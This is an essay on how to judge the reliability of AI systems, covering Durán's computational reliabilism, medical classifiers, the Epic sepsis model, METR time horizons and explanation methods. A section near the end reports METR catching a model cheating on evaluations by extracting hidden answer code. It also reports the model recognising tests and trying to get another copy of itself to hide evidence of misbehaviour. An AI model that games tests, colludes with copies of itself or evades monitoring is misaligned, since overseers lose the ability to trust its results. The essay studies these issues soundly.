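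*Technical performance* covers accuracy and error rates, data handling, validation, tolerance of changed conditions, and the track record of the methods used. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it well enough to catch the bugs, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. For the scan classifier, a hospital would check sensitivity and specificity on scans with known outcomes, results from other clinics and X-ray machines, and whether anyone monitors the recall rate after installation.

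*Scientific practice* concerns how the algorithm relates to established knowledge in the relevant science. Durán is suspicious of systems that are "just a bunch of data analysis", with no accepted concepts or theories behind them. His favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.

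Experts still shaped the scan classifier, though it looks bad by comparison because it learned from pixels and nobody gave it a theory of tumours. They decided whether "cancer" in the training data meant a biopsy result or only a radiologist's opinion, and how many years of follow-up a woman needed before her scan counted as healthy. Durán also allows that a purely data-driven system can earn credit afterwards if the relevant community assesses its outputs against established knowledge, which happens every time a biopsy follows a flagged scan.

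*Social scrutiny* covers replication, debate and experts' acceptance or rejection of a system. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which is dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team accepted limits on when to rely on the system. The scan classifier would need independent replication of the manufacturer's tests, trials like MASAI, and a way for radiologists to report its mistakes and get a response.

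Durán says that neither good technical performance nor sound scientific practice is sufficient, even together. He supports this with the example of a system that performed very well by the usual technical measures.

### A classifier that claimed to recognise criminals

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and 730 of people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted. The network sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954.

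This number is the area under a curve. Suppose the network gives every face a score and the user picks a threshold above which a face counts as criminal. Lowering the threshold catches more of the convicted people but also wrongly accuses more of the others. The curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly accused for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random photo from the criminal group scores higher than a random photo from the other group, so the network would rank about 95 in 100 such pairs correctly.

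Durán writes that the network classified faces correctly about 95% of the time, but the area under the curve does not measure the share of correct classifications, which depends on the threshold. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, for example, the threshold that had the same error rate for both groups would classify only about 88% of faces correctly. The slip doesn't damage his argument, since he would reject the classifier even if it were right about 95% of the faces.

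To check their result, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the two labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs and had not just memorised them. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing, and then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

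Durán thinks that facial traits gave Wu and Zhang no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal. One reason is that developers can manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings. His main reason is that almost nothing besides technical indicators supports the system. What counts as a crime depends on law, and the explanations of crime that researchers take seriously are social, economic and psychological. The network used none of this, and Wu and Zhang did not involve the psychologists and legal officers who Durán thinks should have taken part.

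He compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. The comparison doesn't help his argument much, because someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next week had good reason to believe Ptolemy's tables. A theory's predictions may be worth believing even though their accuracy doesn't prove the theory.

A better argument is that the labels record whom the police wanted and whom the courts convicted. If police officers and judges are harder on people with certain faces, a network can score well by learning their habits, without learning who commits crimes. Nothing known about crime suggests that the pattern would hold for people outside this collection of photographs, either. The score is therefore poor evidence that the network tends to be right.

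This argument treats the indicators as *evidence* of reliability, but Durán's definition can also be read as making them part of what reliability *is*. Durán does not choose between these readings. He writes that indicators either have a property that confers reliability or serve as a means of conferring it. The evidence reading is easier to defend. On the other reading, a system could be right about nearly everyone, in every country, and still be unreliable because its makers ignored criminology, which would be a strange thing for a reliabilist to say.

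Durán also argues that transparency could not have exposed the face classifier, because it is circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. But an explanation such as "the mouth curves this way" would give most people a reason to *reject* the verdict, and Durán concedes something similar in a footnote. Still, nobody needed to look inside the network to learn that it based its verdicts only on faces.

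### Watson for Oncology

A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients, and IBM presented it as more objective and accurate than human oncologists. According to Durán, it succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians. Durán and Jongsma also say that it was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

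Durán blames the local habits that go into specifying, coding and maintaining a system. The case is weaker evidence than he suggests, because agreement with local doctors isn't the same as accuracy. Danish oncologists may have disagreed with Watson because it was wrong, or because good doctors in Denmark and the United States treat the same cancer differently. Durán also mentions reports that IBM exaggerated its claims, so it is not clear how reliable Watson was in the United States. Either way, a Danish hospital could not have relied on Watson's American record.

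### Reliable over which cases?

Watson is an instance of an old difficulty for Goldman's theory, the *generality problem*. We can describe the process that produces a belief more broadly or more narrowly, and the reliability we assign to it changes with the description. Suppose the scan classifier is right about 94% of all scans, 97% of scans from one type of machine and 80% of scans of women with implants. If a woman with an implant is scanned on that machine, all three figures apply, and the pro­blem is to say which one determines whether the radiologist is justified in believing the output. If we describe the process so narrowly that it includes only this scan, its reliability is either 100% or zero, and a belief is justified whenever it happens to be true.

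Durán's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" leaves open which cases count. In a later defence of the view, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) notes that Buijsman has called for a method of determining the range. He adds his own condition that an indicator confers reliability in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. If a face-recognition system was tested on uncovered faces, those tests no longer show that it is reliable once people start to wear masks. Its users should suspend their confidence in it until people stop wearing masks or someone adapts the system.

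A hospital can use this to decide when to stop relying on a figure, but not which figure to start from. A workable rule is to use the figure for the narrowest group that is known to affect the error rate and has enough cases to measure. For the woman with the implant, that means the 80%, unless someone has tested enough scans of implants on her type of machine. The rule requires judgement, and it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants an exact theory of justification. But insurers and doctors face the same choice whenever they apply a statistic to one person, and they don't conclude that statistics are useless.

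Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the process continues after the output, because a person still has to form a belief. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may treat this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. They would therefore assess a radiologist and a classifier together.

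They also object that "most of the time" sets no usable standard. Being right slightly more often than wrong is far from enough for a cancer diagnosis, and they argue that the threshold for reliability should rise with the moral stakes. Philosophers dispute this, and some think that stakes don't affect whether a belief is justified. Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing and acting offers a simpler answer, which is that high stakes raise the standard for acting on an output but not for believing it.

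Humphreys argues that counting successes can also mislead because one sufficiently terrible error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the statistics. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. A software module from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, failed when converting a number to a format too small to hold it.

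Durán replies that we should first ask whether such an error was bad luck. If the system makes the same serious error twice under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic, and its users should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The repetition test won't help much with the scan classifier, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same scan, so almost any error would count as systematic. Looking for a missing indicator is more useful. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. A doctor who checked her history could have caught the mistake.

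### The clairvoyant

The best-known objection to reliabilism comes from a story by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe that the president is in New York. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. Goldman's theory seems to imply that Norman is justified, but to most people he seems irrational, since to him the belief is a hunch.

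The radiologist could be in the same position. Suppose an unlabelled program appears on her computer and starts flagging scans. She doesn't know who made it or whether anyone has tested it, and she believes every flag. If the program happens to be excellent, she is justified under Durán's definition.

Goldman's 1979 paper begins to answer this by adding that the believer must not have had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. The radiologist had such a process, because she could have asked where the program came from, as any sensible doctor would.

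Schmidt and Blatt reply more directly, reading Durán and Formanek as requiring people to give explicit reasons why a process is reliable, which makes the view a hybrid of externalism and internalism. The radiologist with the mystery program doesn't meet this requirement, but a colleague who has read a classifier's trial results does. This reading fits how hospitals should behave. It also keeps the view's main attraction, since the reasons can be about the system's reliability and don't have to explain how it reached each output. But it also implies that Durán's definition is incomplete, because that definition includes no requirement for the believer to meet.

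Because most users can't evaluate a trial themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify both the systems and their users' training. A radiologist could then cite the certificate as her reason for believing an output.

Knowing about a scar can also defeat the radiologist's reason to believe a flag. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a restatement of the view, holds that a reliable process gives people "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs, meaning reasons that further information can defeat.

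*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a well-founded belief may not be knowledge. One image classifier told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. It is correct when it labels a wolf in the snow "wolf", and it may even be reliable on wolves if most of them are photographed in snow. But it could easily have been wrong about the same wolf on grass. The paper turns to a *safety* condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Justified belief may be enough for a hospital, but the hospital should still want to know whether its classifier depends on an incidental feature such as snow.

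### Indicators without weights

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two scan classifiers. One has higher sensitivity on old scans, but its developers worked without radiologists. The other has slightly lower sensitivity, but its team included many breast specialists and a small trial supports it. Computational reliabilism does not determine which is more reliable. Durán concedes that indicators may conflict and that he has no complete account of their order or weight, which he thinks vary with the context and with people's values and goals.

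Durán could reply that science generally works without a formula for weighing evidence, and that nobody rejects microscopes for that reason. This is fair, but reading the indicators as evidence allows a better reply. If indicators matter because they help predict how often a system will be right, each should be weighted by its predictive value. A large trial on the hospital's own patients would then count for more than the development team's expertise, because it measures performance where the hospital needs it. But this reply conflicts with Durán's claim that scientific practice is strictly necessary, since a hospital with enough good evidence of performance under varied conditions could manage without it.

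### Does explanation come back in?

Durán presents his view as an alternative to looking inside the algorithm, but it is hard to judge whether an algorithm embodies sound science without knowing something about how it works internally. For example, he describes BenevolentAI's knowledge graph early in the chapter as a way of making the system transparent, and later counts the same graph as a reliability indicator because it builds medical knowledge into the system.

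The volume that contains Durán's chapter also has one by a critic, Ramón Alvarado. The preprint of his chapter, *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024), raises three challenges. One is that features internal to an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. The others concern opacity related to errors and how warrant passes from the indicators to the outputs. Schmidt and Blatt quote Alvarado's remark that people need some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors", and they conclude that computational reliabilism can't bypass transparency altogether. They say certifiers should receive a "construction model" that lists a system's main parts, the crucial design choices, and the problems its developers foresee.

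Durán's best defence is to distinguish knowing about a system from explaining an output. His definition of transparency requires someone to show how the system reached a particular output. A construction model describes the system once for all scans, and engineers can write one for a network whose individual outputs nobody can explain. On this defence, the hospital or its certifier needs to know what data the classifier learned from, what its labels meant and where it is likely to fail, but the radiologist can be justified in believing a flag without knowing why the classifier raised it.

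## What a reliability figure shows and what it leaves out

A radiologist who accepts a flag because of the classifier's record is relying on figures that are easy to misread. Suppose a manufacturer tells the breast clinic that its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women have cancer, about one flag in twelve is correct, but the radiologist might take the figures to mean that nine in ten are.

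Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy women, which is 990. So 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, or 8.3%. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*. It depends on both the classifier and how common the disease is. In a clinic for women who have already found a lump, where perhaps 10% have cancer, half of the classifier's flags would be correct.

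A flag that is probably wrong can still be useful. This one raises the woman's chance of having cancer from 1% to 8%, which justifies another look, though not surgery. But the figure is a problem for Durán's requirement that a reliable algorithm's outputs be true most of the time. Although 90% of this classifier's labels are true, 92% of its flags are false, so whether it meets the requirement depends on which outputs are counted. This is the generality problem again. A radiologist looking at a flag needs to know how often flags are correct.

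### What an average leaves out

Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in almost everything else that a hospital cares about. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and used this to define four dimensions of reliability for AI agents: predictability, robustness, consistency and safety. They turned these into twelve measures scored from 0 to 1, most of which also make sense for a scan classifier.

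Predictability includes *calibration*, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. If the classifier gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of cancer, about 80 of those women should have cancer. If only 60 do, the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To score calibration, the team sort cases into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

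A program that gave every woman a 1% risk of cancer would be perfectly calibrated in a population where 1% have it, but it would be useless because it couldn't help identify who has cancer. So the team also measure *discrimination*, or how well stated confidence separates successes from failures, using the area under the ROC curve. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination. For a prediction made with 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

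*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The formula is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. A classifier that correctly classifies 90% of scans from the old X-ray machine and 72% from the new one scores 0.8. The score covers only the changes somebody thought to test.

*Consistency* matters most for agents and language models, which may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Suppose an agent books follow-up appointments and succeeds 90% of the time, with each run independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. A second agent always succeeds on nine of ten equally common kinds of booking and always fails on the tenth. It also averages 90%, but if each task is repeated eight times, it succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks, and staff can learn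 which bookings to make themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the result is always the same and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time. The first booking agent would score 0.64 and the second 1.

The safety measure accounts for the severity of failures. It multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, and subtracts the product from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The team leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. Their safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Over 100 tasks, an agent that exposes a patient's records once scores 0.99, and so does an agent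 that commits four minor violations, so a hospital would do better to ask for the list of violations.

### What a clean record proves

If the clinic tries a system on 300 independent cases and sees no failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates at that confidence level. A system with a 1% failure rate would have no failures in 300 cases 4.9% of the time (0.99^300).

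According to the statistical rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. To establish that rate through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

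The trials also have to be independent and similar to the cases the system will handle in use. If a fault appears only on one type of X-ray machine, 300 clean scans from another type provide no evidence about it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays.

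At the alert threshold in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. Its area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

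In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The tool was probably also less accurate than claimed because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well on old records by detecting that suspicion without giving the doctor any new information.

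Results also differed greatly between hospitals. The meta-analysis of external tests, covering 922,754 cases, found an average area under the curve of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

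All this is now history for many hospitals. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using scores from the period just after each had installed it. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

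| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, the old version had areas under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. But although the model is best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, an alert there is less likely to be correct than one at Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common. And if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

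The unit of counting also affects the result. The table counts each visit once, but when Wong and colleagues counted individual alerts, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that occurred within 12 hours. The table also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises against using their scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

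The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert might count as correct because it prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

The new version improved on the old one but is much harder to follow, because it combines many decision trees, whereas the old one was a logistic regression. Epic also changed the method in response to criticism and added local tuning, so the improvement does not show that opacity helped. The old model's simple form did the hospitals little good while its contents were proprietary.

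### METR's time horizons

Researchers can check a sepsis alert against what happened to the patient, but AI agents do long, varied tasks, so a single accuracy figure depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task an agent can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

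On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who knew only the 50% figure might give the agent work that takes a person an afternoon, and it would fail about half the time.

The two figures come from the same curve. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.6. The 95% horizon would then be about two minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. These values are extrapolations, too uncertain to rely on. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting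 in March 2026, after publishing the figures for this model.

A 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds half the time on every task or always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. So when the agent fails a task, it often can't do that task at all, and trying again won't help.

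The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's longest tasks, and the estimates became very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

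The 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it excludes those runs, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

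The choice depends on what the figure is for. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes by reading the answers doesn't do its job. For someone who wants to know what the model can do, 11.3 hours may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

METR published a new version of its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information,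 puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but the doubling time fits the earlier trend of about four months.

### Test tasks and real work

Figures from inside OpenAI are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. An agent that can complete half of the tasks that take a person a working week should complete well over half of these shorter ones. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

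In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do. "Wrong" is too strong, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin gives these differences more weight and quotes METR's own list of them: the tasks involve no other agents, put little pressure on resources and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. The comparison with OpenAI is also rough, because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself.

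Still, a firm that wants to know whether an agent can do its work should give more weight to OpenAI's kind of figure than to METR's. Both sets of data show a steep upward trend. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks in which the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail.

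They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months, their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but rewording a request could make some fail.

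Recent models did improve on other measures, with better calibration and fewer rule violations. On τ-bench, the most common violation is now charging or refunding the wrong amount. But better calibration hasn't always made it easier to pick out the bad answers. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors at giving successes higher confidence than failures.

The general finding is probably right, but the overall score exaggerates the lack of progress. It excludes safety, where the gains are clear. Tool failures had little effect on most models, so there was little room for improvement on that measure. The consistency formula also rewards an agent that always fails. An old model that never solves a task scores 1, while a new model that solves it three times in five scores 0.04. This may partly explain why small models often scored at least as high as large ones on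 consistency, although the team suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

The team also acknowledges that two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, that it tried only one setup on each, and that another language model judged the safety violations. Newer models have since appeared. None of this justifies assuming that a more accurate agent must be proportionately more reliable.

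How much the shortfall matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable unsupervised.

### Flawed tests and models that recognise them

A test can also give the wrong result because its questions or answer key contain errors. The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of them, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these than on the full set. So was calibration, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

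Errors in a test's answer key matter more as systems improve. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 98%, and nobody can tell from that score alone whether the system really fails 2% of the time. Somebody has to check the answers, because adding more questions of the same quality doesn't help.

A harder problem arises when a model can tell it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Through its monitoring, OpenAI had also found cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

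This does not show that the model behaved better in tests than elsewhere. It cheated quite openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR is concerned about later models. If one shows far fewer problems, it may be better behaved, or training may have made it better at avoiding detection, and its test results could be the same in both cases.

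The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, so it can't put a limit on how often a model fails in real use if the model behaves differently in tests. For such a model, 300 trials without a failure, or even 300,000, show only that it rarely fails in tests.

### What more testing can settle

More testing can fill many of the gaps in a reliability figure. Anyone can measure calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes, or consistency by running the same task again. Testing is also the right response to changed populations, provided it is local and ongoing. Researchers found the differences between Michigan and Emory, and the outdated threshold in the London breast clinics, by checking the scores against new patients, and nobody needed to understand the models to correct the thresholds.

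Rare and severe failures are harder to rule out by testing, because the number of trials needed soon becomes impossibly large. Aviation and nuclear engineers supplement tests by modelling how a system might fail, which requires knowledge of its parts. Without that knowledge, an organisation can still limit the damage. For example, if an AI agent needs a person's approval to refund more than £50, the firm can lose at most £50 on each refund the agent issues alone, regardless of how the model works or how often it fails. The harm from a missed tumour can't be capped in this way, although having a second reader check the scan helps.

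Testers can also miss a problem because they don't know to look for it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project passed every test on the recorded outcomes. The sepsis model's use of antibiotics as an input is a similar case, and a doctor could have questioned it after reading a list of the model's inputs. That check requires some knowledge of how the model works, but much less than an explanation of every alert would provide.

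When a model recognises tests, monitoring its real use can catch some of what the tests miss, as it did at OpenAI. But monitoring works only if the model hasn't also learned to avoid it. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't check this, and that checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also favours leaving the model's written reasoning out of training, so that the model is under less pressure to conceal its intentions there. That reasoning is useful as evidence only to the extent that it reflects what produces the model's behaviour.

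## Whether explanations of AI systems are true to the system

Suppose the radiologist asks why the classifier flagged a scan, and the software shows her the scan with the edge of a mass coloured red. She finds the picture convincing because she would have looked there herself. But the network may have flagged the scan because of something else, such as a metal clip in the corner of the image. An explanation is *plausible* if it fits what an informed person expects, and *faithful* to the degree that it identifies what produced the output. The radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the picture, but someone has to experiment on the network to judge how faithful the explanation is.

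Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A coloured patch may line up with a lesion even though altering that part of the image hardly changes the prediction. Or a faithful explanation may look medically absurd because the network depends on something irrelevant. The absurd explanation is more useful to a hospital because it exposes a fault that the convincing one would hide.

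Rudin gives an example from the courts in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts arrests. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a rule like "this person will be arrested because they are black" could match the tool's predictions quite well even if the tool had no information about race.

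COMPAS may still treat black defendants unfairly. But if Rudin is right, the explanation is wrong about how the system works, and demanding that its makers delete race from the inputs would achieve nothing.

### How LIME explains one case

LIME, the method that fits a small readable model around a single case, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Applied to the scan classifier, it would work like this:

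1. Divide the scan into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies of the scan, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for "recall".
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original scan.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which patches are present, using no more than about ten patches.

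The fitting step finds the linear model *g* that minimises the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over the copies *z*, where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for a copy, *g*(*z*) is the linear model's prediction of that score, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest coefficients in *g*.

Suppose only two patches matter, one containing a mass and the other a metal clip. The classifier scores the full scan at 0.9. The score falls to 0.8 with the mass greyed out, 0.3 with the clip greyed out, and 0.2 with both greyed out. A linear model fits these scores exactly, with a base of 0.2 plus 0.6 for the clip and 0.1 for the mass. The radiologist would learn that the classifier flagged the scan mostly because of the clip, and she could ignore the flag.

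Now suppose the classifier scores the scan at 0.9 when both patches are present and at 0.2 otherwise. No linear model can reproduce those scores. If the four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each patch a weight of 0.35 and predicts that greying out one patch would lower the score from about 0.73 to 0.38. The score actually falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result.

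They also tested LIME on product-review classifiers that were simple enough to read directly, so they knew which words LIME should find. The classifiers used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME's explanations are true to small text classifiers, but a network that reads scans is a much harder case. Because LIME samples at random, it can also give somewhat different explanations of the same output, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

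### How a saliency map marks a region

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image. The simplest kind colours the pixels with the largest *gradients*. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a toy model's score were three times the brightness of pixel A plus half the brightness of pixel B, the gradients would be 3 and 0.5, and the map would highlight A.

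The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but the radiologist may want to know the effect of removing the tumour altogether. If the network's score is already close to its maximum, making the tumour slightly fainter may not change it, so the map may leave the tumour dark even though removing it would reverse the diagnosis. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients as the image goes from blank to complete. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels and gives a coarser map of the regions that count towards a particular label.

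Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only where in an image the network responded. Rudin shows two maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. If a map highlights a mass in red, a radiologist can't tell from it whether the network responded to the mass's edge, its density or a scratch on the detector in the same place.

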